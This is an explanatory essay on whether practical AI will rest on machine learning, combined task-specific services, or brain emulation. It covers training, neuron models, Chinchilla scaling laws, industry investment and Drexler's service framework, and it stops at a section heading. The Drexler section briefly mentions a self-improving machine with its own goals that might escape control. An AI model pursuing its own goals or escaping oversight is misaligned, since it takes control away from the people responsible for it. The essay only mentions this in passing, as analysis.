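# Machine learning or brain simulation: which will practical artificial intelligence rest on?

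## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do work that calls for intelligence when people do it, such as translating a letter, finding a bug in a program or planning a delivery route. Researchers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about what kind of program such a computer should run. Four answers still have serious defenders, and some forecasters have predicted success for each.

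Machine learning is the answer most people now know from daily use. Engineers write a program containing numbers called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts them to fit data or earn reward, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Deep learning, the leading branch, uses many-layered networks of simplified artificial neurons. Its most visible products are general-purpose models, which are single large models that people can use for many different tasks. The researcher Eric Drexler instead expects a large collection of task-directed services that have general ability only as a group, which he calls comprehensive AI services. Advocates of whole brain emulation want to scan a brain and run a faithful copy of it on a computer. Advocates of brain-inspired AI want to use the brain's principles without copying a particular brain.

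These answers overlap. A service in Drexler's scheme can be a trained model, and most brain-inspired designs still have to learn from data. Machine learning and copying the brain differ most, because machine learning gets its information from examples of the work, while brain copying gets it from measurements of an organ that already does that work.

### How engineers train a model

Suppose a program estimates taxi fares with the formula fare = w × distance, where w is the only parameter and starts at 1. The engineers have a single record, a trip of 3 kilometres that cost 6 euros. The program estimates 3 euros, which is 3 too low, so the squared error is 9. The training procedure calculates how the squared error changes as w changes. The slope is 2 × 3 × (3 − 6) = −18, and the minus sign means that a slightly larger w would give a smaller error, so the procedure increases w. With a step size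 of 0.05, w becomes 1 + 0.05 × 18 = 1.9 and the estimate rises to 5.70 euros. One more step brings w to 1.99 and the estimate to 5.97 euros. The procedure has used the record to get close to the price of 2 euros per kilometre, which the engineers never entered.

Engineers train a large language model in the same way, but with billions of parameters instead of one. The record is a stretch of text, and the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slope for every parameter at once. When there is no correct answer to compare with, engineers use reward, shifting the parameters to make outputs that scored well more likely. Trained parameters also produce the intermediate steps that systems can generate before a final answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have made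 large gains by letting systems generate these steps, and have also continued to train larger models.

Unlike w in the taxi example, which is the price per kilometre, a single parameter in a large language model usually has no meaning that anyone can state.

### How neuroscientists build a brain simulation

A brain simulation is any computer model of neural tissue that reproduces some of its activity. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides the work into three parts. First, experimenters record activity in a living animal, using electrodes or fluorescent markers that light up when a neuron is active. Second, after the animal dies, they fix its brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Tracing a whole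 nervous system this way produces a connectome, a complete wiring diagram of the neurons and the synapses that join them. Third, modellers write equations for the neurons and connect them as the diagram prescribes.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a digital neuron as a formula for how a neuron behaves given certain inputs. A common simple version is the integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage V follows the equation τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I, so incoming current I pushes the voltage up while a leak pulls it back towards its resting value V₀. The constant R sets how strongly the current acts, and τ sets how slowly the voltage responds. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and its voltage resets to a low value. The spike becomes input to every neuron downstream. The connectome determines which neurons contribute to I, and recordings help determine τ, the threshold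 and the strengths of the synapses. More detailed models also track the ion channels in the cell membrane, and according to Schons, a single neuron in these models often has millions of parameters.

He gives the fruit fly as an example. In 2024 a group at UC Berkeley took the measured wiring of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The resulting firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well for this one behaviour.

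### Why people confuse the two

Neuroscientists call the last step "model fitting". As in the taxi exercise, they adjust parameters until the model's output resembles the measurements. Two projects reported in November 2026 are both called "digital twins", which shows how blurred the vocabulary has become. *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (张, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that an international team built digital twin brains from the scans of 6,986 people. Each twin consists of biological equations for 90 connected brain regions, and the team tuned it until its simulated scanner signal came as close as possible to that person's scan at rest. The tuned parameters are estimates of biological quantities, including the balance between excitation and inhibition.

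According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford University's planned digital twin of the human brain will be a foundation model, or large general-purpose model. The team intends to train it on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. Such a model can predict brain signals without having any part that corresponds to a region, a cell or a synapse. Whether a model is fitted to data therefore does little to distinguish machine learning from brain simulation, and a better test is what the fitted parts represent.

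The other source of confusion is ancestry. Artificial neural networks descend from McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, a paper that a neuropsychiatrist and a mathematician wrote together. Historians and scientists often treat it as a landmark of cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in animals and machines, as Abraham, in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, notes. McCulloch and Pitts started from the observation that a nerve cell either fires or does not, and treated each firing as a true or false statement. They made five assumptions:

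- A neuron's activity is all-or-none.
- It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active within a short period.
- The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
- One active inhibitory synapse prevents firing altogether.
- The structure of the net never changes.

These neurons can compute logical functions. A neuron with two excitatory inputs that needs both of them computes "A and B". If it needs only one, it computes "A or B". If B's input is inhibitory, the neuron can compute "A and not B". By wiring such neurons together, McCulloch and Pitts could build a net for any logical expression in a certain class. One of their examples is an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin briefly, but only cold if it stays there. They wrote the two conditions as formulas and derived a small net that satisfies them.

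McCulloch and Pitts did not regard their result as a description of the brain. Their fifth assumption was that the structure of the net does not change, but real nerve cells become easier or harder to excite with use, and learning changes them permanently. McCulloch and Pitts answered that any net that changes in these ways behaves equivalently to some fictitious net of unchanging neurons, but they added that neither of them considered this equivalence "to be a factual explanation".

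Later researchers kept the summing of inputs and the threshold-like response, but made the connection strengths adjustable so that networks could be trained. They had no reason to take those strengths from an animal. Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on scales from "pure simulation" to full emulation, and their examples of the low end are typical artificial networks, which have a single type of neuron and no representation of time. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame rather than feathers and flapping. An artificial network can still help explain how a brain function might work without being a model of a particular brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap that gave the field much of its vocabulary, note that neuroscientists use artificial networks to explain the functions of brain systems qualitatively.

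### Simulation and emulation

In the wide sense just given, a whole brain emulation is a very demanding kind of brain simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, distinguish the two more sharply. In their terms, a simulation produces the same outputs as the original, by any means, when given the same inputs and starting conditions. An emulation does so by implementing the original's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail.

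Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction in symbols. The original has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for inputs I, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once the states have been matched one to one. Taken strictly, this definition would probably rule out emulating any brain, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and tiny differences at the start then grow until the copy no longer behaves like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the copy's errors need only be smaller than the noise already in the brain.

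McCulloch and Pitts remarked that other assumptions about the skin's receptors would yield the same illusion from different nets, so outputs alone cannot settle the matter. Zanichelli and colleagues make a similar point with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the event or report having no memory of it. This is a good argument about copying a particular person, but it proves less about AI in general, because a diary is a tiny data set and general-purpose models learn from a vast range of writing by many people. The diary holds too little information to determine the contents of one brain, but this doesn't show how much general ability a model can learn from text.

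*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum requirements for a model to count as a brain emulation. The short list on the report's website requires approximately all the neurons, an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, diverse cell types, neurons at least as detailed as the integrate-and-fire kind, and a time scale fine enough for single spikes. For an emulation to count as "whole", the full text of the report requires 90 percent of the neurons, while the website requires 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate and may still be inaccurate.

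That short list omits plasticity, the changes in synapses through which a brain learns and remembers. Schons, in his own essay, counts plasticity as indispensable, along with hormones and some cells that are not neurons. He says no existing model has all the components he requires. His stricter list seems right for practical AI, because a copy of an engineer's brain that could not learn anything after the scan would do the engineer's job poorly.

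### Three questions that forecasts merge

Someone who says "machine learning will win" could mean at least three things: that it will be the most widely used approach, that it will be the first to reach human-level AI (AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people), or that it best explains what intelligence is.

Whether an approach works, whether it explains intelligence and whether it arrives first are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. People rely on aeroplanes for air travel, though aeroplanes explain little about birds. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that brain emulation could likewise succeed without explaining anything. They argue that copying a brain requires a database of its parts and the local rules by which they change, but no insight into how the parts produce intelligence. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*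 treats when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a separate question from whether its arrival would matter. Even if an emulation worked perfectly in 2060, other AI might already be doing most of the work it could do.

Predicting when AI will reach "human level" requires a definition of the term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, collects eight competing definitions of artificial general intelligence. Some compare the machine with a typical worker and others with the best human experts. The report also distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when products widely include it and when it measurably changes the economy.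 A researcher who predicts general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be correct. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the delay with electricity is a weak guide to how long AI will take to affect the economy.

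Forecasts about use also need a measure, because "dominate" has no standard unit. In a count of deployed systems, a spam filter counts the same as a model that serves a hundred million people. Revenue leaves out free models and systems that companies run for their own use. The share of tasks done comes closest to what "practical" means, but it requires a list of tasks and a decision about whether, for example, an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of filing. Machine learning leads on all three measures in late 2026, when nobody sells the labour of an emulated brain, so the choice matters mainly for forecasts about later decades.

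Whether a forecast about AI proves right can depend on how the outcome is measured. Suppose that in 2050 a few thousand emulated scientists earn most of the revenue from AI, while billions of ordinary trained models translate, sort and drive. A forecaster who had predicted that emulation would dominate would be right by revenue and badly wrong by number of deployed systems. Similarly, if a company sold forty narrow trained models under one name, a forecaster who had bet on machine learning and one who had bet on combined services could both claim that the product supported their forecast. Neither could show the other to be wrong unless they had agreed beforehand how to count it.

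## The case for learning from data

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira advised their colleagues to stop looking for an elegant theory of language. They noted that physicists explain a great deal with formulas such as f = ma, but that even an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They expected programs that learn from huge collections of ordinary text to do better than programs whose rules experts write by hand.

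Halevy and his co-authors drew their main evidence from speech recognition and machine translation, the biggest successes of machine learning on language at the time. They attributed these successes to the supply of examples rather than to the tasks being easy, since both are harder than sorting documents into categories. The European Union's translators and television captioners produce matched inputs and outputs every day, for reasons unrelated to AI. A researcher who wants a program to label parts of speech has no such supply, and must pay trained annotators who work slowly and often disagree.

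"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" also argues that quantity makes up for poor quality. The Brown Corpus, a standard collection from the 1960s, holds a million carefully labelled words. In 2006 Google released word counts from a trillion words of web pages, full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences. The paper judges the second collection more useful because it is a million times larger and so captures even rare expressions. Its clearest example is a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object from a picture and fills the hole with pieces of other photographs. The results were poor when the program could draw on thousands of photographs, but the same algorithm worked quite well with millions.

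Writing knowledge down by hand is also expensive. Project Halo, an attempt to encode a chemistry textbook in formal logic, cost $10,000 per page. At that price, encoding the trillion web pages that existed in 2009 would have cost ten quadrillion dollars.

Some of the article's advice is now out of date. Halevy and his co-authors favoured large tables of memorised phrases and distrusted abstract representations that correspond to no word, but today's language models consist almost entirely of such representations. They correctly expected the information to come from data, even though they were mostly wrong about what kind of program would hold it. This is some evidence that the argument for data doesn't depend on one technique.

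### The bitter lesson

Ten years later, Sutton (2019) argued more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI research had repeated a pattern over seventy years. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, but then progress slows and others overtake them with a general method that uses far more computation. Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (machine learning from reward), identifies learning and search as two methods that keep improving as computation grows. Search means trying out many possible courses of action before choosing one.

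He attributes the mistake to how short research projects are. The cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but a researcher's computing power seems fixed over the few years of a project, so building in knowledge by hand looks like the only way to get better results. Over a longer period, much more computation becomes available, and elaborate hand-built systems are often hard to adapt to use it.

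Rich Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Deep search beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and cylinders, but later replaced them with deep networks that had very little built-in structure. The structure they kept includes convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image and was partly inspired by studies of the visual cortex.

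The details of the game programs partly support Sutton. According to Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, the Go program AlphaGo learned from 30 million moves in 160,000 human games before it improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became stronger. But Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, combined search with a database of 700,000 grandmaster games and stored solutions for endings. AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had to begin with 65,000 recorded games because the game was too large to learn from self-play alone. Sutton also chose his own cases, and in most of them success is easy to score, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to work that has no agreed measure of success.

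In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton criticizes the habit of building in "how we think we think". He doesn't mention brain simulation, though supporters of machine learning sometimes cite the essay against copying the brain. Someone who scans a brain and copies it needs no theory of thought, as Sandberg and Bostrom argued in their roadmap, so the essay is a stronger argument against programs designed around a psychologist's account of reasoning than against whole brain emulation. It does give one reason to expect learning to arrive first. Twice as many chips let a developer train a larger model at once, but they don't supply the wiring diagram or synapse strengths that a brain simulation team lacks.

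### Aeroplanes and birds

Schons's comparison of language models to aeroplanes follows an old argument. *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, part of a university textbook, describes two ways to study flight. One is to dissect birds, bats and insects and assume that whatever they share is necessary for flight, which leads to flapping wings like those of Icarus. The other is to look for the principles of flight and build machines that use them, even if the machines resemble birds in no other way. The second method produced aeroplanes and aerodynamics, the theory that explains how both aeroplanes and birds stay up.

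The flight analogy is a good reply to anyone who claims that a machine must copy the brain to be intelligent. It is weaker as a forecast, because we cannot tell from flight whether intelligence is similar. Engineers could measure a wing's lift before anyone had flown a powered aeroplane, but for most of their field's history AI researchers had no comparable measure of progress towards general intelligence. The textbook also acknowledges that birds are still much better at flying through forests. A machine built on other principles can be better for most commercial uses and still do badly at something the animal finds easy.

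The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepts the comparison but uses it to argue against deep learning. Aeroplanes improved enormously after 1903, he writes, but no amount of improvement would have taken one to the Moon. That required rockets, which work on different principles, and he thinks human-level intelligence will likewise require something other than deep learning. He may be right, but his example doesn't support copying the brain, since a rocket resembles a bird even less than an aeroplane does.

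### From a score to a scaling law

Advocates of machine learning now have a more direct way to measure progress, which starts with an objective that a computer can calculate without human help. For a language model, the objective is to reduce the error in predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it, and developers can use the unlabelled text that Halevy and his co-authors recommended. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text.

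Gradient descent, the procedure from the taxi example, then lowers the loss. It does not guarantee that a bigger model or more text will help by any particular amount. Researchers had to find out how much each helps by training many models and comparing them.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and described their losses with a formula:

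L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The term with N is the extra loss from a model that is too small, and the term with D is the extra loss from too little training. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more training data.

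An earlier study by Kaplan and others had recommended that a developer with ten times the computing budget make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text, and companies had followed that advice. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from the formula that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, should therefore have been about four times smaller and trained on about four times as much text. To test this, they trained such a model, Chinchilla, on the same computing budget. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, it cost less to run than Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

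The published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in one of the paper's figures and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's lead co-authors later confirmed, and rounding in the printed values added to the error. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter as the best ratio. The corrected ones give about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla actually had, and they are:

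L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion. The penalty for model size is 0.081 and the penalty for data is 0.075, so the predicted loss is about 1.97. The table repeats the calculation for other budgets, with the change split equally between parameters and tokens. Its last column converts each loss into the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gives to the actual next token.

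| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of Chinchilla's | 22 billion | 0.44 trillion | 2.05 | 12.8% |
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 13.9% |
| Ten times Chinchilla's | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.92 | 14.6% |
| A hundred times Chinchilla's | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.89 | 15.2% |
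| Unlimited | – | – | 1.82 | 16.2% |

Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss that can still be removed. The improvement is steady, but each step requires an increase ten times as large as the last.

Small differences in loss can matter. The same formula gives Gopher a loss of about 2.00, only 0.03 worse than Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on the exams. A slightly better average can include a large improvement on the few tokens that require knowledge or reasoning, such as the answer at the end of a calculation. But forecasters can't tell from the loss which abilities will improve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes loss as falling smoothly and predictably with compute, data and parameters, but it also discusses the limits of that pattern, including emergent abilities, which seem to appear only in larger models, and inverse scaling,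 in which larger models do worse on a task.

The constants are also uncertain estimates. Besiroglu and colleagues give the floor E a standard error of 0.03, more than half the reduction in loss from a tenfold increase in compute at Chinchilla's scale. The usual fitting method, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines, starts from 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps whichever result fits best. The form of the equation is open to question too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that two standard regression methods, which assume no such formula, fit the losses better. For the case for learning, it is enough that the curve keeps falling and that developers can estimate roughly how far before they pay for a large training run. Hoffmann and colleagues successfully made such an estimate for a model more than four times larger than any they had used for the fit.

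### Why an unfinished model can earn money

The top row of the table also supports an economic argument for machine learning. A developer with a tenth of Chinchilla's budget gets a loss of 2.05 instead of 1.97. The cheaper model is worse, but it can do many of the same jobs to a lower standard, and customers may pay for that while the developer raises money for the next model. Progress in machine learning can therefore come in many steps, each of which produces something to sell or at least to show investors.

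A brain copy may not divide up in this way. A team that has traced 40 percent of a human brain has no reason to expect a program that does 40 percent of a person's work. The program might have a visual system with nothing to interpret what it sees, or a language area with no memories to talk about. Even a complete wiring diagram might produce no useful behaviour if the synapse strengths were wrong. World Finance's *The race to build a mind* calls emulation "a harder sell for investors", and the long wait for a first product is a good reason for that.

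This contrast has exceptions. Halevy and his co-authors noticed that many machine learning tasks seem to need a threshold amount of data before a program does well, and very small language models write text too incoherent to sell. A partial brain model can have scientific value, as the fruit fly simulation did when it reproduced the response to sugar, and governments fund science without expecting revenue. The economic argument therefore explains why private money goes to machine learning and gives reason to expect that this will continue, but it provides no estimate of how well a finished emulation would work.

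### Where things stand in late 2026

Deep networks are now the standard method for images, video and speech, according to *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, and companies also use them to generate text, computer code and designs for molecules. Other kinds of machine learning are also still used, including gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Sublime thinks deep networks are a poor basis for general intelligence but agrees that nearly all current AI methods rely on them. Brain simulation has no comparable list of commercial products.

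Capital spending is the clearest measure of commitment. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) calculates from company accounts that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They had spent over $515 billion since January and expected to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year, up from the about $640 billion planned at the start of the year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives $207 billion for the quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, with most of the money going to chips and data centres. These totals cover whole companies, so they include some buildings and machines that have little to do with AI.

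Revenue is growing too. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that sales at Microsoft's cloud division Azure rose 48 percent to $33.2 billion in the quarter that ended in September, and that Google's cloud sales more than doubled. Finance.ua reports that Amazon's cloud business grew 39 percent to $46 billion. Cloud sales include ordinary storage and computing as well as AI, so they are an upper limit on what these divisions earn from AI. Google's search business offers a better sign of everyday use. The AI answers that Google has added to its search page are so popular that they have made search less profitable, because the company hasn't yet found a way to earn as much from them as from ordinary links.

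Investors have become uneasy. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, in the third quarter of 2025, but a deficit of $45.2 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Microsoft was the only one of the four companies with cash left over. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost $500 billion in market value in a day. The scaling formula helps to explain the worry. At growth of 84 percent a year, spending takes almost four years to increase tenfold, and at Chinchilla's scale a tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by only about 0.05. Cheaper chips and better training methods shorten the wait, but if they don't shorten it enough, companies will have to slow down or find customers who pay much more for each improvement.

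Sarma and colleagues at RAND observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Some of those scores are inflated because test questions have appeared in training data. Even so, the fast turnover is hard to reconcile with the view that learning from data has stopped producing new abilities. Sarma and colleagues also count investment as a useful signal for forecasters, since investors lose money when they are wrong. In October 2026, however, the companies' executives and shareholders were interpreting the same results differently.

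### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun helped develop the convolutional networks that Sutton cites, and he is probably the best-known critic of the idea that language models will lead to human-level AI. Part of his objection is that text leaves things out. A child learns that unsupported objects fall, and that a person behind a door still exists, long before reading about either. A model that learns mostly from writing gets these facts second-hand and incompletely.

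LeCun also objects that language models produce one token after another, and that each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones. If the chance is 1 percent and the errors are independent, a 500-token answer stays acceptable with probability 0.99^500, which is less than 1 percent. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that a system can't recover from an error, which is doubtful. A system can detect a mistake and go back, and many now write out and check intermediate steps before they answer. A wrong token is also often harmless, since there are many ways to phrase a correct answer.

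LeCun's proposed replacement for language models also relies on machine learning, which is what matters most for a forecast about methods. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a system built around a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the system acted in a certain way. It would learn largely from video and other sensory data. It would predict an abstract summary of the missing part of a scene rather than every pixel, so it wouldn't have to guess the position of each leaf on a tree. Engineers would train its networks by gradient descent on data. If LeCun is right, machine learning will still have supplied the right models, though companies may have spent a great deal of money on the wrong ones. He draws ideas from neuroscience and psychology but doesn't propose scanning brains.

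Other critics' objections also do little to change the choice between learning and brain copying. Sublime lists what general intelligence would need, including adaptability, common sense and a long-term memory of problems already met. He points out that AlphaStar could at first play only one of the game's three races, on maps it already knew, while a human beginner copes easily with a new map. That was a fair criticism of a program from 2019. General-purpose models have since overcome part of this limitation by handling many tasks in one system, though learning continuously from experience after training remains a separate problem. World Finance similarly suggests that language models may need perception, a body and continual learning, all of which would be additions to a learning system.

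Sutton's essay points to a related disagreement among people who favor learning. He wants machines that can make discoveries, as people do, and he warns against filling them with what people have already discovered. Language models take in a great deal of this from human writing. On one reading, they still follow the bitter lesson, since nobody wrote their knowledge in by hand and they improve with computation. On another, their dependence on human text is the next thing a more general method will overcome, as AlphaGo Zero overcame the need for human games. But the rules of Go determine who won, and it is much less clear what could measure success in running a hospital or writing a good history book.

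Forecasters should therefore separate the prediction that practical AI will rest on today's language models from the broader prediction that it will rest on machine learning, though people often combine the two. The first could prove wrong within a few years. The second would be wrong only if the dominant approach became one that doesn't adjust its parameters to data or reward, so it would still be right if LeCun's programme succeeded.

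### Did hardware and money choose the winner?

Another objection is that machine learning leads for reasons other than merit. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Deep learning is her main example. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at the huge number of simple multiplications these methods require. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast at them because drawing a video game involves similar arithmetic. Once researchers used GPUs for neural networks, methods that had looked hopeless began to outperform their rivals.

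The hardware lottery then makes it harder to switch to other methods. Chip companies design their next products for the methods that already sell, programmers write software for those chips, and an idea that needs a different kind of circuit starts with a slow prototype and poor results. This makes Sutton's historical argument look less general. He found that methods that exploit computation win, and Hooker would add that they exploited the kind of computation that happened to be cheap.

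Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, looked for signs of the resulting concentration in the topics of AI papers on a large preprint server. They found that the diversity of the research had stopped growing in recent years. Papers with authors from private companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and were cited more often. Company researchers also specialised more in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation.

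Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) report in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* that industry hired about 21 percent of new AI doctorates in 2004 and almost 70 percent in 2020. It built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. University groups usually can't test an idea at full scale. Sublime makes the same complaint about AlphaStar, whose results only companies with large research departments and vast computing power had been able to match. Sutton, who takes the other side, admits that working on one approach leaves less time for another.

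The breakthrough that persuaded most researchers came before the spending of hundreds of billions, which is the best reply to the claim that money made the choice. That breakthrough was AlexNet, an image recognition network that came from the University of Toronto in 2012 and used a large set of labelled pictures and GPUs that anyone could buy. Companies may have narrowed the field since then, but around a method that had already beaten its competitors in public tests. Klinger and his co-authors can't fully separate the influence of companies from researchers' own judgement, because a field would also become less diverse if most of its members had correctly noticed what works.

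Luck with hardware is harder to dismiss, since GPUs came from the games industry. But it explains less about brain simulation than about unusual kinds of neural network. The equations of an integrate-and-fire neuron also consist of simple arithmetic repeated many times, so modellers can run them on GPUs. Brain modellers have mostly lacked the information to put into the equations, which GPUs can't provide. Hooker's objection is stronger for some brain-inspired methods, which chips built for spiking neurons might have made more competitive.

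If her argument is right and learning won mainly because of the hardware that existed, then an investment of more than $700 billion in a single year, much of it in chips for today's models, makes learning's lead more secure for at least as long as those chips are in use. Someone who thinks the wrong method won has reason to fund alternatives, but also to expect that most practical AI in the next few years will still come from learning.

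## The case for many combined AI services

A company using machine learning could train one system to do every job, or many systems that each do one job and pass work among themselves. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the best-known case for many systems. Drexler accepts machine learning but objects to the picture of advanced AI as a single machine that has its own goals and improves itself.

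That picture goes back at least to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1966 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) examined how such a machine might escape control. Drexler worked alongside Bostrom but thought this framing was based too much on human minds. He proposed starting from how engineers make AI. They choose a problem, decide what kinds of solution to search through, write down an objective, train a system, test it and release it. The result is a product that does a task, and Drexler expected this process to keep producing more and better products.

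### What counts as a service

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. It delivers a limited result, with limited resources, in a limited time. One of his main examples is translation, where the job ends once the system has turned one text into another. An excellent translator might need to know a lot of psychology, history and chemistry, but Drexler argues that this knowledge wouldn't give it plans of its own. If developers train it for both quality and efficiency, time spent on anything except the text lowers its score, so training should remove such distractions. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, compares this with designing a racing car for speed and a bus for passengers, which produces two different vehicles rather than one good at everything.

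This argument is strongest for systems that have finished learning. Shah points out that people who worry about agents are mostly thinking of systems that learn or plan while in use, for instance by writing to an external memory.

Drexler treats finished systems as the normal case because he separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for being able to learn, and an expert intelligent for being able to perform. An expert taking a drug that blocks new long-term memories might still solve hard problems brilliantly. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a model and then releasing a fixed version. They can also pool the experience of a fleet of self-driving cars to train the next version. A brain combines learning and acting with evolved drives, so a faithful copy would include much of what Drexler thinks engineers can leave out.

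No single service has to be general. Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, illustrates this with older machines. The human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers did better by building a car, a crane and a gun. Drexler adds a service that develops new services, which cars and cranes lack. When a client needs something that no existing service can do, the development service builds one that can. The whole set is then generally intelligent, in the sense that it can keep acquiring new abilities.

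### One request, four services

Suppose a city's transport office asks which bus routes lost the largest share of their passengers between 2024 and 2025. A combined system could divide the request like this:

| Service | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The office's request | A list of steps and a limit on computing time |
| Retrieval | A description of the data needed | Passenger counts for every route in both years |
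| Coding | The counts and the calculation wanted | A program that ranks the routes by percentage lost |
| Checking | The request, the data, the program and its result | Approval, or a list of faults |

The program ranks route 12 first because its passenger count fell from 400,000 to 150,000, a loss of 62.5 percent. The checking service flags a route 12A that appears only in the 2025 data, with 230,000 passengers, and the retrieval service finds the city's announcement that it had split the line. The two routes together carried 380,000 people, so the real loss is 5 percent. The coding service corrects the program, the office gets its ranking, and all four services stop.

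Engineers can test each of these services separately and replace the coding service without changing the others. They can also have rival services write the program and compare the results. Drexler relies heavily on such independent checks, which are already common in engineering. The checks help only if the checker is likely to detect what the coder missed. If the two are copies of one model, both may miss route 12A.

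Suppose the 2024 counts exist only on handwritten forms, which none of the services can read. A development service would have to ask the office about the forms, train a new service on samples to read them, test it and add it to the others. Drexler's claim that services can amount to general intelligence depends on automating this kind of development, which is much harder than automating anything in the table.

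### Research without a self-improving machine

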